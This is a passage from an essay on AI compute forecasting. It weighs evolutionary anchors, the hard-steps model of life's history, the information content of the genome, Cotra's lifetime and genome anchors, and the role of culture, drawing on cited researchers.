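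These are sensory circuits, so the study doesn't directly explain how crows solve problems. For the evolutionary argument, a bird brain that differs more from ours is better evidence that there are several routes to a crow's intelligence, but weaker evidence that the crow's route could lead to greater intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that don't easily extend to anything else.

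Luck could also lie in the features or history that all these animals share. According to Shulman and Bostrom, neurons evolved only once and might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use opsin proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure part of that ancestor's physiology may likewise have made large brains possible later. One online commenter cites old fossil data in which relative brain size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after the mass extinction that ended it. If that extinction was a lucky accident, crows and elephants benefited from it as we did, though it is less clear that octopuses did.

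Convergent evolution also hasn't given any other living species human-level abilities. That could mean the step from a crow's or an ape's intelligence to ours is hard, or that the first species to take it prevents others from doing so. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user, so a civilisation would usually be the only one on its planet even if its kind of intelligence were easy to evolve.

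Shulman suggests three possible conclusions. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. There may instead be a hard step between clever animals and people. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we observe only because observers descend from it. Choosing between these possibilities requires a different kind of evidence.

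### Late arrival and hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival suggests Earth was lucky. He compared the average time intelligent observers would take to evolve, if nothing interrupted the process, with the time a planet stays habitable. The first depends on biology and the second mostly on the star, so we have no reason to expect them to be similar. If evolution usually took much less time than was available, we should find ourselves on a young planet. But Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion. Carter concluded that evolution usually takes far longer than the time available. On this view, most planets stop being habitable before intelligent observers evolve, and the few that produce them tend to do so late.

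A hard step, in this theory, is a necessary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated how such steps behave with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, you could tell the locks apart by their opening times. But suppose each person gets only one hour for all five, and you hear only about those who succeed. One success might have times of 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still stand out, but the other three look the same, because anyone who spent longer on them failed. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in about a quarter of an hour in the successful cases.

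For the same reason, hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over a successful planet's history, however different their difficulty. The time left over at the end should be about as long as the gaps between them. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step m in a sequence of n hard steps, on a planet that stays habitable for a time T:

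average date of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

With four steps, the last comes on average four-fifths of the way through the habitable period, about when people appeared. Carter first proposed one or two steps, assuming a habitable period of ten billion years. He later raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

The model also limits how many hard steps there can have been. For a single hard step, twice as much time gives about twice the chance of success. For n steps in a row, the chance grows as the time to the power n, so twice as much time multiplies it by 2^n. Among planets that succeed within T years, the share that have already succeeded by year t is therefore (t/T)^n. For Earth with seven hard steps, that makes

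(4.4 / 5.5)^7 ≈ 21%

So only about a fifth of successful planets would have been as early as Earth. Shulman and Bostrom take this as a sign that there were fewer than eight hard steps, but the cutoff is soft. With ten steps the share is still 11%, and it doesn't fall below 5% until there are fourteen. The calculation does rule out the possibility that evolution needed luck at every stage. With a hundred hard steps, only one successful planet in five billion would have a fifth of its time left.

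The same mathematics has also worked for cancer, where a cell has to collect several unlikely mutations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which Hanson co-wrote, notes that researchers proposed the model for cancer in 1953 and that data on the timing of cancers have confirmed the power law. These data show that sequences of hard steps behave as Carter and Hanson said, but not that the history of life was such a sequence.

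The timing argument doesn't reveal how hard any one step was, because a single step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would leave the same record as one with a chance of one in a hundred.

### The last six million years

Our lineage split from the chimpanzees' about six million years ago, which is about a thousandth of Earth's habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one came within those six million years. The other six could have happened at any time in the 4.4 billion years that Earth has been habitable, so the chance that any of them also came in the last six million is about 6 × 6/4,400, or 0.8%. Shulman extends the claim to the whole history of primates, which began 55 to 85 million years ago. This version is less secure, because the same calculation gives a 7% to 11% chance of a second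 hard step in that period.

Erdil went further and suggested that the change from apes to humans happened too quickly to be a hard step. That is right if the step could begin only once there were apes, because hard steps typically take hundreds of millions of years even on lucky planets. But if other animals could have taken it much earlier, the wait was far longer than six million years. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the set of traits that separates us from our closest relatives as an unlikely step.

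A hard step between apes and people would matter most for AI. Programmers don't need to repeat the origin of life or of multicellular bodies, and they can study the brains of living animals, but neither fact would help them with this step. Shulman points out that such a step would also mean that AI as capable as a chimpanzee or a mouse might give little warning of human-level AI.

### Whether there were any hard steps

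Carter assumed that only unlikely steps could have delayed our evolution for four billion years, but geologists can think of other causes. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major innovation appeared reasonably soon after the environment allowed it.

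They argue that humans evolved late because the conditions we need arose late. Their main example is oxygen. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. Complex cells and animals need less oxygen than people do, but they too could not have existed on the early Earth, which had almost none.

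Mills and colleagues collected eight published lists of proposed hard steps, all of which include the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. They have to explain why these steps seem to have happened only once. They mostly argue that the evidence of other attempts has vanished, or that the first success blocked later ones. Plants, for example, can photosynthesise because an ancestral cell took in a bacterium over a billion years ago, and many biologists thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would have recognised them as a second case.

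On human intelligence, they argue that other animals have precursors of nearly every ability that makes us good at technology. Several species related to us may also have evolved human-like intelligence before we displaced them. This makes it less likely that human intelligence was a hard step, though a precursor isn't the full ability. The researchers say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. Their five leading candidates for hard steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, much as Carter's theory predicts.

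If they are right, the timing of our arrival is no longer a reason to think Earth was lucky. Even if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, an engineer wouldn't have to repeat that luck or the long wait, because a simulation can start with as much oxygen as its animals need.

Watson replied to the reassessment by adding such delays to the model. After oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, it took about 500 million years for oxygen to build up, and after complex cells evolved it took a billion years or more before large animals appeared. If no hard step can happen during these delays, and D is their total length, the average date of the last step becomes

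(n × T + D) / (n + 1)

With T at 5.7 billion years and D at 1.5 billion, Earth's history fits two or three hard steps better than four. Watson's candidates for the hard steps are photosynthesis, complex cells and people.

Astronomers may be able to test this. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours to be extremely rare on other planets, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on planets that are old enough. Finding many would be strong evidence that photosynthesis was not a hard step. It would be much weaker evidence about whether animals with nervous systems usually evolve into species capable of engineering.

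### Converting luck into computation

Erdil first considered a pessimistic view, in which the bound should be a million times higher if Earth's amount of computation produces intelligence on only one planet in a million. On this view, the estimate might be worthless because nobody knows how rare success is.

The AI researcher John Schulman (not Carl Shulman) commented that this overstates the correction. Running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for many times as long, because the long search can build on what it has already found. Erdil agreed but didn't think this solved the problem. In an infinite universe the number of failed planets could be arbitrarily large, so the bound would be unlimited even if it depended only very weakly on that number.

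He then noticed that the hard-steps model puts a number on Schulman's point. Suppose there are ten hard steps. Two Earths have twice the chance of success of one, but a single Earth with twice the time has 2^10, or about a thousand times, the chance. In general, if the chance grows as time to the power N, and one planet in 10^20 succeeds in the normal time, a single planet needs about

10^(20/N)

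times as long to have a good chance. Erdil took the 10^20 from Hanson's work on aliens, which suggests that civilisations expanding through space start about a billion light years apart. He estimated that a cube of that size contains around 10^20 planets. If the simulation does the same amount of computation each year, the total rises by the same factor as the time.

| Hard steps (N) | Extra time | 10^41 FLOP becomes |
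|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 6 | about 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

Erdil used ten steps, an estimate he attributes to Hanson, and concluded that luck might raise the compute estimate by only a factor of 100, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. His own figure would rise from 10^45 FLOP to 10^47.

That conclusion depends heavily on N. Watson's revised count of two or three steps gives a factor of 10^10 for two steps and about 5 million for three, if we keep the 10^20. The 10^20 is also uncertain, since it relies on treating the absence of visible aliens as evidence that they are rare. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. The uncertainty in the 10^20 matters enormously with one or two steps but hardly at all with ten, where even one success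 in 10^24 planets would raise the factor only from 100 to about 250.

The formula also assumes that all the steps are about equally hard. Suppose instead that nine of the ten would each take ten times the habitable period on average, and the tenth would take 10^11 times the period. The chance of passing all ten is still about one in 10^20. Extra time soon makes the nine easy, but the tenth still takes 10^11 times as long as Earth had. The factor of 100 is therefore a best case. We can't tell from the historical record how far we are from it because, as Hanson's locks show, hard steps of very different difficulty look alike on a planet that passed them all.

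Extra time doesn't make up for some kinds of bad luck. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* allows for "try-once" steps, which a planet either passes or fails for good. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible example, in which nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets but in a form that can't develop into anything like a human brain. The animals that have them might then fill every niche where a better form could have started. The dates of later events would look normal. If 5 of the 20 orders of magnitude came from steps like this, then even with ten ordinary hard steps a project would need 100,000 separate runs, each about 30 times as long as Earth's history, or 3 million times the computation of running Earth's history once.

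A programmer rerunning evolution would have some advantages that Earth lacked. Disasters can wipe out the animals that carry an important innovation, but a programmer can restore a saved copy. Shulman and Bostrom raise such losses as an objection to Carter's assumption that hard steps are permanent. The programmer can also copy one success into every other simulated world. Copying matters because later generations have to wait for earlier ones, which leaves a rerun short of time. If twice as many animals produce twice as many useful mutations, then doubling a population that shares its successes should help about as much as doubling the time. Separate planets do worse because each has to pass every step by itself. But the programmer has to recognise a success before copying it, and the first nervous system with a good architecture might look no better than the others.

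L should also include only the luck that a rerun has to repeat. Most of the proposed hard steps came before the first neurons. If those steps account for all the improbability, a simulation that begins with working neurons can leave L near 1, even if intelligence is extremely rare in the universe. If ten equally hard steps share the improbability and one of them separates apes from people, that step alone would take about 100 times the habitable period. If nearly all the improbability lies in that one step, no feasible rerun would succeed. Convergent evolution makes the first possibility more believable for intelligence up to that of a crow or an octopus. For the later evolution of human intelligence, there is only the timing argument, which allows one hard step and can't show how hard it was.

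## What selection has stored in the genome

Evolution has already produced human intelligence, however much luck that took, and nearly every human cell carries a copy of the result in its DNA. Engineers who could read that result, or write something equivalent, would not need to repeat evolution's search. This would make H, the head start, very large in the formula for the total requirement. How large depends on what the genome contains and how hard the useful parts would be to find another way.

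### The size of the answer

DNA is a long string built from four kinds of unit, so each position can store at most two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions:

3 × 10^9 positions × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

This is a maximum. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) think the genome probably contains far less information, because much of the sequence is to some degree random. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) start from a similar figure of 700 megabytes. At least 7% of the sequence is under purifying selection, which means that small changes there usually reduce fitness. Counting only that 7% leaves 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

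Peck and Waxman then argue that this way of counting is unreliable. They consider a model in which the effect of every position depends on all the others. Evolution improves a random genome one change at a time and stops when any further change would make it worse. With 5 million positions, it stops after only about 17 improvements. Every position is then under purifying selection, so the count would be 10 million bits, even though selection has left nearly all of the genome unchanged.

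The 49-megabyte count could also be too low. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 positions, each under such weak selection that it held only 0.088 bits of information, for a total of 88 bits. Parts of the genome where nobody can detect selection could therefore contain a good deal of information, though the total for the genome cannot exceed 750 megabytes.

Even at its maximum capacity, the human genome holds far too little information to list the brain's connections. At the low end of Cotra's range, the brain has 10^14 synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit the genome can hold. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024) estimates that listing the connections in the human cortex alone would take at least 10^15 bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast,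 can hold 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons takes only about 90,000.

A worm's genome could therefore specify each connection separately, but a human genome has to contain rules for growing connections, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours". Development and learning have to settle the details that the rules leave open. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, one of the co-authors, calls this limit on what a genome can specify the genomic bottleneck.

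### A short answer can be expensive to find

The size of a solution is a poor guide to how much searching it takes to find. In the Avida experiments, the shortest program for the logic function EQU has 19 instructions, each drawn from a set of 26, which amounts to about 90 bits, or 11 bytes. Yet evolution needed tens of millions of trials to find a program for EQU, even with rewards for simpler functions.

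Dividing Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution by the genome's capacity gives almost 2 × 10^31 FLOP per bit, roughly a million times the computation used to train GPT-4. This overstates the computation behind the human genome, since the same computation also produced the genomes of every other animal. Even so, the genome's small size of 750 megabytes doesn't imply that engineers could find it with little computation.

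Engineers have to find their own equivalent of the human ability to learn, because they can't yet derive it from the genome. Geneticists published the human genome sequence long ago, and copying it takes almost no computation, but it only works inside a cell. It controls which proteins the cell makes and when, and a brain results from billions of cells following those instructions while responding to each other. No one can yet calculate the finished brain from the sequence, or identify the part of it that makes people good at learning.

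### How fast selection can add information

Geneticists have also tried to put an upper limit on how much information selection has stored in the genome by calculating how quickly selection can add it. This calculation is especially useful for the last six million years, because it might show how much the genome had to change to turn an ape's brain into ours.

Selection adds information by determining which offspring reproduce. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has chosen one in eight, which adds at most three bits. The geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the actual rate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He found that the rate was proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces the old one. His standard value for that loss gives about 0.29 bits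 per generation. He estimated that animals had gained around 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 and defends it in a postscript, Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. He counts only information that makes a difference to an animal's traits. For example, a population gains one bit if half its members have blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only the blue. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the limit is

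log₂(N / 2) bits per generation

which is one bit for four offspring. The brain has to share this with the immune system, the limbs and everything else under selection.

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. According to Worden's account, each animal in MacKay's model has a genome of G bits, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies. In a population of random genomes, the number of good bits typically varies by about the square root of G, so removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. Sex then shuffles the survivors' genomes, which restores the variation. For a genome of 10^8 bits, the gain can be around 10,000 bits per generation. Without sex, the gain is only about one bit per generation, because good bits that arise in different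 animals can't end up in the same genome.

Worden thinks the model is irrelevant to any real species because it just adds up the good bits. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme doesn't work, however good the others are. He also objects that evolution has to discover good versions of genes before selection can spread them. These objections are fair when a new ability needs several new parts to work together, but weaker for traits that depend on many small genetic differences, a pattern that Hledík and colleagues describe as common. If hundreds of variants each make a brain slightly larger, adding their effects may be a good approximation.

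Other work suggests that a universal limit of about one bit is too strict. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that Kimura's relationship holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when parents' genes recombine. The blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a strict limit, but an addendum reports that a simple simulation of a sexual population did not match that limit.

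Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that does not assume fitness is a sum:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the size of the population, and C measures, in bits, how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are under selection. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit is about N times higher than the early limits, but populations can approach it only when selection on each position is weak. In the paper's example, a population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03 allow 600 bits per generation.

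To apply these rates to our own lineage, we need the number of generations since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. At 25 years each, six million years is 240,000 generations. (Worden counts 10,000 generations in two million years, but that would make each one 200 years long.)

| Rate | Bits per generation | Most that 240,000 generations could add |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
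| Worden's limit with four offspring, or MacKay's model without sex | 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| Example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 18 megabytes |
| MacKay's model with sex and a genome of 10^8 bits | about 10,000 | 12.5 megabytes, the whole genome |

In the last row, selection would have set every bit correctly after about 10,000 generations, so the limit no longer matters. The third row is the mathematical maximum, and the real gain was probably much smaller. Hledík and colleagues say the genome is unlikely to have gained a tenth of its capacity in a million generations, at the same 600 bits per generation. Some selection was probably too strong to be efficient, and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

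Worden concludes from the low limit that no animal's brain design can contain more than about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, assuming that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain over 100 million generations of animals. Human brains would then share about 99% of their design with those of other primates and differ mainly by having more of the same circuits. These conclusions don't follow from the higher limits, though they may still be true. Even 18 megabytes is small by AI standards. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Qiu and colleagues adjusted takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

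None of this shows that the last step was easy. Worden considers a theory that human language depends on one mental operation that appeared suddenly within the last 200,000 years. He calculates that if the change needed 24 bits of new design all at once, a breeding population of about 10,000 had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing it, and he rejects the theory. He seems to reject it too quickly, because if every generation has that chance, we should expect such a change about once in 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. But the odds fall rapidly as the change gets larger, and by the same reasoning a jump of 60 bits, less than eight bytes, would take over 100 trillion generations. So if there was a hard step between apes and people, it could have required extremely little new design.

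### Networks grown from small genomes

Can a small genome produce a network that already works before it learns anything? Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks, one for the brain and a much smaller one for the genome. Each neuron in the brain network has a label made of binary digits. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the whole brain network without storing each connection. The procedure repeats four steps:

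1. Train the brain network on a task for a short time.
2. Train the genome network to predict the resulting connection strengths from the labels.
3. Replace the brain network's connections with the predicted ones.
4. Train the brain network again from this new starting point.

The researchers then measured how well a newly generated brain network performed before any training. In the two image tasks below, random guessing is right 10% of the time.

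| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

For the digits, a genome network of about 2,000 numbers generated the 600,000 in the brain network. Shuffling the generated connections reduced performance to chance, so the result depended on their arrangement. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed 3,500-fold still played very well without training.

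Zador's group also expected compression to keep the features that are useful for other tasks. This worked only sometimes:

- A compressed network for digits was no help in recognising clothes. It learned slightly more slowly than a random network, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.
- A compressed network for photographs helped with house numbers as much as a full copy did, although it passed on 92 times fewer numbers. Passing on only the first layer worked better with compression than without. Passing on only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch.
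- A simulated cheetah trained without compression often found odd ways to move, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. Compressed versions ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%.

On the photographs, compression gave the network a better start but didn't make it learn faster from there. This limit matters because the human advantage over other animals seems to come largely from what we can learn.

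The networks also shrank by factors of only up to a few thousand, while fitting the cortex into the human genome would take a factor of at least 100,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger brains may allow much higher compression. But a genome that small might not be able to describe a useful brain.

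The experiments didn't use evolution, which is their main limitation for estimating how much computation a rerun would need. Gradient descent trained both networks, and the genome network learned directly from what the brain network had learned during its "life". Animals can't pass on learning through their genes like this. The experiments show that compact genomes for good networks exist, but not that blind selection would find them in a reasonable time. They do suggest that searching over compact genomes could reduce the computation needed, because a search that adjusts 2,000 numbers needs far fewer trials to estimate a direction of improvement than one that adjusts 600,000. However, each change to a genome affects many connections at once and may be harder to exploit.

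### The genome as source code

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks engineers can build AGI without repeating evolution's search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the source code that programmers write to train an AI system. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to running the training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained system. Programmers take over evolution's role by writing the code themselves. If he is right, the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution is irrelevant to how much computation AGI will require.

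Byrnes mainly argues that automated search is worth using for things that are hard to design by hand but quick to test. A program that recognises trucks in photographs has to deal with too many details of shape and colour for anyone to write it by hand, but it runs in milliseconds, so a computer can test it millions of times. A learning algorithm may take weeks on a supercomputer to test once, but it relies on a few general principles that people can work out, such as that things which happened before will probably happen again. Byrnes observes that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Automated searches only adjusted some of the settings.

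Another reason to expect the brain's learning algorithm to be fairly simple is that people can learn rocket engineering, though none of our ancestors did anything closely resembling it while selection was shaping their brains. An algorithm that can learn something so new can't depend much on specific knowledge of the ancestral world.

If the algorithm is simple enough for people to understand, Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has written it yet. He replies that nobody could have built GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2015, because nobody had invented the transformer, the design it uses. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help us predict how long the next invention will take. His history also needs a small update, because systems such as AlphaEvolve now search for algorithms automatically, though unlike natural selection they don't search blindly.

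### What engineers might still have to rediscover

On the opposing view, the general learning algorithm is only part of what makes people intelligent, and the rest is hard to discover just by thinking about it. Animals have many inborn behaviors. Spiders build webs, and rats that have never met a fox still fear the smell of one. Children seem to be born with tendencies to attend to faces, copy adults and explore, and these may determine what the learning algorithm learns.

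A few genes can have large effects of this kind because they can rely on the surroundings. If children reliably see adults react with fear to dangerous snakes, a genome that makes children notice snakes and copy that fear doesn't need to encode each dangerous species. Genes can also act on circuits that have already learned something, for example by connecting one to another. Such instructions may be short but hard to guess, because they work only in a particular brain and environment.

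Byrnes accepts that brains have a separate system that calculates rewards. He expects engineers to ignore most of it and write their own reward functions, starting with something obvious and fixing it by trial and error. An AI system doesn't need instincts about heart rate or hairy spiders. The disagreement is therefore about how many trials it would take to find rewards and starting tendencies that lead to general intelligence, and how long each trial must last.

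Running a human-sized brain for 30 years takes about 10^24 FLOP. If a thousand full lifetimes of trial and error were enough, the search would take roughly 10^27 FLOP, and a million lifetimes would take 10^30. Cotra's evolution anchor is equivalent to 10^17 lifetimes. There have been 240,000 generations since the chimpanzee split, and 10,000 breeding adults in each would make 2.4 billion lives, or about 2 × 10^33 FLOP. That estimate leaves out everyone who didn't breed and assumes all our ancestors had brains as large as ours. Still, someone who started with a design as good as an ape's brain could repeat that much selection with tens of millions of times less computation than the anchor. If the change from apes to people was a hard step, they might also need to repeat the luck.

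Shorter tests would reduce all these figures, but an engineer may need years of simulated experience to find out whether a reward function produces a competent scientist.

### The lifetime anchor

If engineers can write the equivalent of the genome themselves, the remaining cost is one round of learning. Cotra's lifetime anchor estimates this from the computation a human brain does while growing up:

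10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The 10^9 seconds are about 30 years. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, also by Byrnes, reports Cotra's estimate that this much computation would have cost around $10 million in 2019. DeepMind had already used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, so she multiplied it by a range of factors centred on 1,000, which makes the typical requirement 10^27 FLOP. One reason was that many AI models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Another was that, in a comparison of other technologies, human-built devices typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts. She also thought that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative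 AI already.

Byrnes objects that the comparison with other technologies counts the inefficiency of human devices twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer needs to match a brain. At the efficiency he assumes for existing chips, such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human devices are inefficient makes no sense if the first calculation already includes that inefficiency.

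He thinks the right factor is probably well below 1. Thirty neurons might form a loop that only produces a regular rhythm, and a programmer can produce the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. But he is assuming that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that people could understand but have not yet found, and that is very different from today's neural networks. He says he doesn't exactly believe all of this. If it is true, he thinks there is at least a 25% chance that training AGI would cost less than $10 million once the algorithm is well developed.

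Training GPT-4 later took about 21 times as much computation as the unadjusted anchor of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 was not AGI, so 10^24 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2023. Cotra can explain this by saying those methods were inefficient, and Byrnes by saying they lacked a necessary algorithm. If the methods are merely inefficient, more computation and steady improvements should be enough. If an algorithm is missing, more computation may help little until someone finds it, after which progress could be very fast.

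### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor lies between repeating evolution and repeating one life. With one adjustable parameter for each byte of the genome, the AI system would have about 750 million. That is a small network by current standards. Most of the cost comes from the tests, if each one takes a long time to give a result. Suppose training needs one test per parameter and each test takes a full human lifetime. The total is then

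7.5 × 10^8 tests × 10^24 FLOP = 7.5 × 10^32 FLOP

This is only an illustration of how a small genome can imply a large requirement. The result is within a factor of about three of the estimate for all the lives since the chimpanzee split, but both rest on such rough assumptions that the agreement means little.

Byrnes was sceptical of the genome anchor when Cotra's report came out, and he later developed his comparison with source code from that criticism. He argues that the genome corresponds to the program that trains a network and the parameters correspond to what the network learns, so using the genome's size to set the number of parameters confuses two different things. The criticism is convincing if people write the learning algorithm, but the anchor makes more sense if they have to find the genome's contents by automated search and can't break the problem into shorter tests.

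### Whether pretraining resembles evolution or a lifetime

Developers build language models in stages. The first and usually largest is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. It isn't obvious whether pretraining corresponds to evolution, which produced the newborn brain, or to the learning that happens after birth.

Pretraining works more like learning during a lifetime than like evolution, because it adjusts individual connections, while selection can change only genes. The network also learns facts, such as the capital of France, that no genome contains. What it learns doesn't have to pass through a genomic bottleneck either. The 16-gigabyte Llama model takes up about 20 times as much space as the whole human genome, so it has room to memorise details that selection would have had to leave out.

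Pretraining is more like evolution in its role. It happens once, uses far more data than any person sees, and produces a starting point for later learning. Developers then adjust the model with much less data, and users can teach it a new task with a few examples. Like evolution, pretraining produces a mechanism that nobody designed in detail. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3's trained network learns in a way, since its later layers use what earlier ones compute, and that an automated search produced this ability. But he doubted that it was the kind of learning AGI would need.

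His reason was that people change as they think. Someone working on a hard problem for a week may form a new concept on Monday and depend on it by Thursday. GPT-3's parameters didn't change after training, so it could build on what it had worked out only while that text was still in its context window. Newer models weaken this contrast by reasoning at length and keeping notes, but their parameters usually still don't change. Whether notes can replace changes to the network itself is an important open question.

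If pretraining plays the role of evolution, GPT-4's developers obtained their starting point with about 5 × 10^15 times less computation than the evolution anchor. They needed less partly because people had already designed the network and written the text. They would still have to make a system that learns well from its own experience, which may take an amount of computation closer to the lifetime anchor. If pretraining instead corresponds to a lifetime of learning, GPT-4 used the computation of 21 lifetimes and still couldn't do much of what an ordinary adult can.

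## What culture and institutions store

GPT-4's developers could train it on text that held knowledge people had built up over thousands of years, hardly any of which is in our genes. Human skulls probably stopped getting bigger at least 200,000 years ago, according to *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023). Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing about 6,000. A child born just before farming would have had a brain much like a modern child's, but would have grown up unable to read, do long division or smelt iron. A successful rerun of genetic evolution would produce a learner like that child, who would still have to acquire most of what a modern engineer knows.

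### How culture accumulates

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, beyond what one person could invent. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, which turns forward but can't slip back. People copy a technique accurately enough to keep it, and later someone improves it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed mathematical models that treat culture as a second system of inheritance, which evolves alongside genes. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna build on this work, arguing that people owe their success mainly to sharing information across communities and generations, and much less to the power of individual brains.

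Culture stores many techniques that are hard to invent but easy to copy. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, in Eurasia, but anyone who has seen a cart can understand the idea, and later inventors used it in mills and clocks. Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many". Schoolchildren now use fractions, decimals and a symbol for zero to solve problems that the cleverest adults of earlier societies could not have solved.

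Chimpanzees and orangutans have local traditions of tool use too, but the evidence that they imitate or teach is weak, according to *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours*. The paper also reports that young children can invent these tool uses by themselves. The presence of such a technique in a group of apes therefore doesn't show that apes have built on each other's discoveries.

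Culture also affected how our genes evolved. Once a group has useful techniques, individuals who learn them well tend to leave more descendants, so selection favours brains that are good at learning. Better learners can then maintain more techniques, which makes learning even more valuable. Henrich and Muthukrishna think this feedback added 56 billion neurons to the human brain over about two million years, and also led to longer childhoods and the menopause.

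Copying a harpoon is much easier than inventing one, so it isn't obvious why copying techniques should require such a large brain. Selection for learning from others may also improve the ability to solve problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested this by comparing Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. All the animals lived in zoos, in similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the theory, though other differences between the two species could also explain the result.

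If this feedback was important, the last part of a rerun would need animals that live in groups and learn from each other. This might not take much extra computation, because the other animals are already part of the population. But a programmer who tested each candidate brain alone could remove the pressure that made human brains so good at learning.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether people are born with better brains in general or with a particular talent for learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, they gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities, or reaching food with a stick. Six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's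 gaze, or understanding a hint about where food was hidden. Each participant worked with a human experimenter for a total of three to five hours over several days.

| Tasks | Children correct | Chimpanzees correct | Orangutans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and the chimpanzees each did better on some of the physical tasks. The children were better at judging causes before acting, for example, while the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using a stick. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better in both rows. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have an early talent for social learning, which lets them absorb everything else from their culture. They expected a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few distinctively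 human skills.

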